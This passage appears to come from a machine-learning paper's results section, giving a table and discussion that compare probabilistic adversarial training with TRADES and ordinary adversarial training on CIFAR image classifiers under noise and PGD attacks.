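| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% | 54.50% | 22.48% | 46.90% |
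| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 77.33% | 53.56% | 26.74% | 56.24% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% | 53.54% | 17.50% | 59.78% |
| The same, without weights | 82.96% | 32.15% | 79.81% | 53.21% | 16.84% | 59.83% |

On CIFAR-10, the new method is 3.3 points better than TRADES under noise and 16.3 points worse under PGD attacks. This trade-off could suit a system that faces random disturbances, but it is a poor one for a system that faces attackers.

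The weights seem to contribute little. At β = 0.001, an image with a loss of 5 is weighted only 0.5% less than an image with no loss. Adding the weights raised robustness to noise by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-100. With a larger network, adding them raised it by 3.1 points on CIFAR-100, but such small differences in weight can hardly explain that gain, so some of it may be variation between runs.
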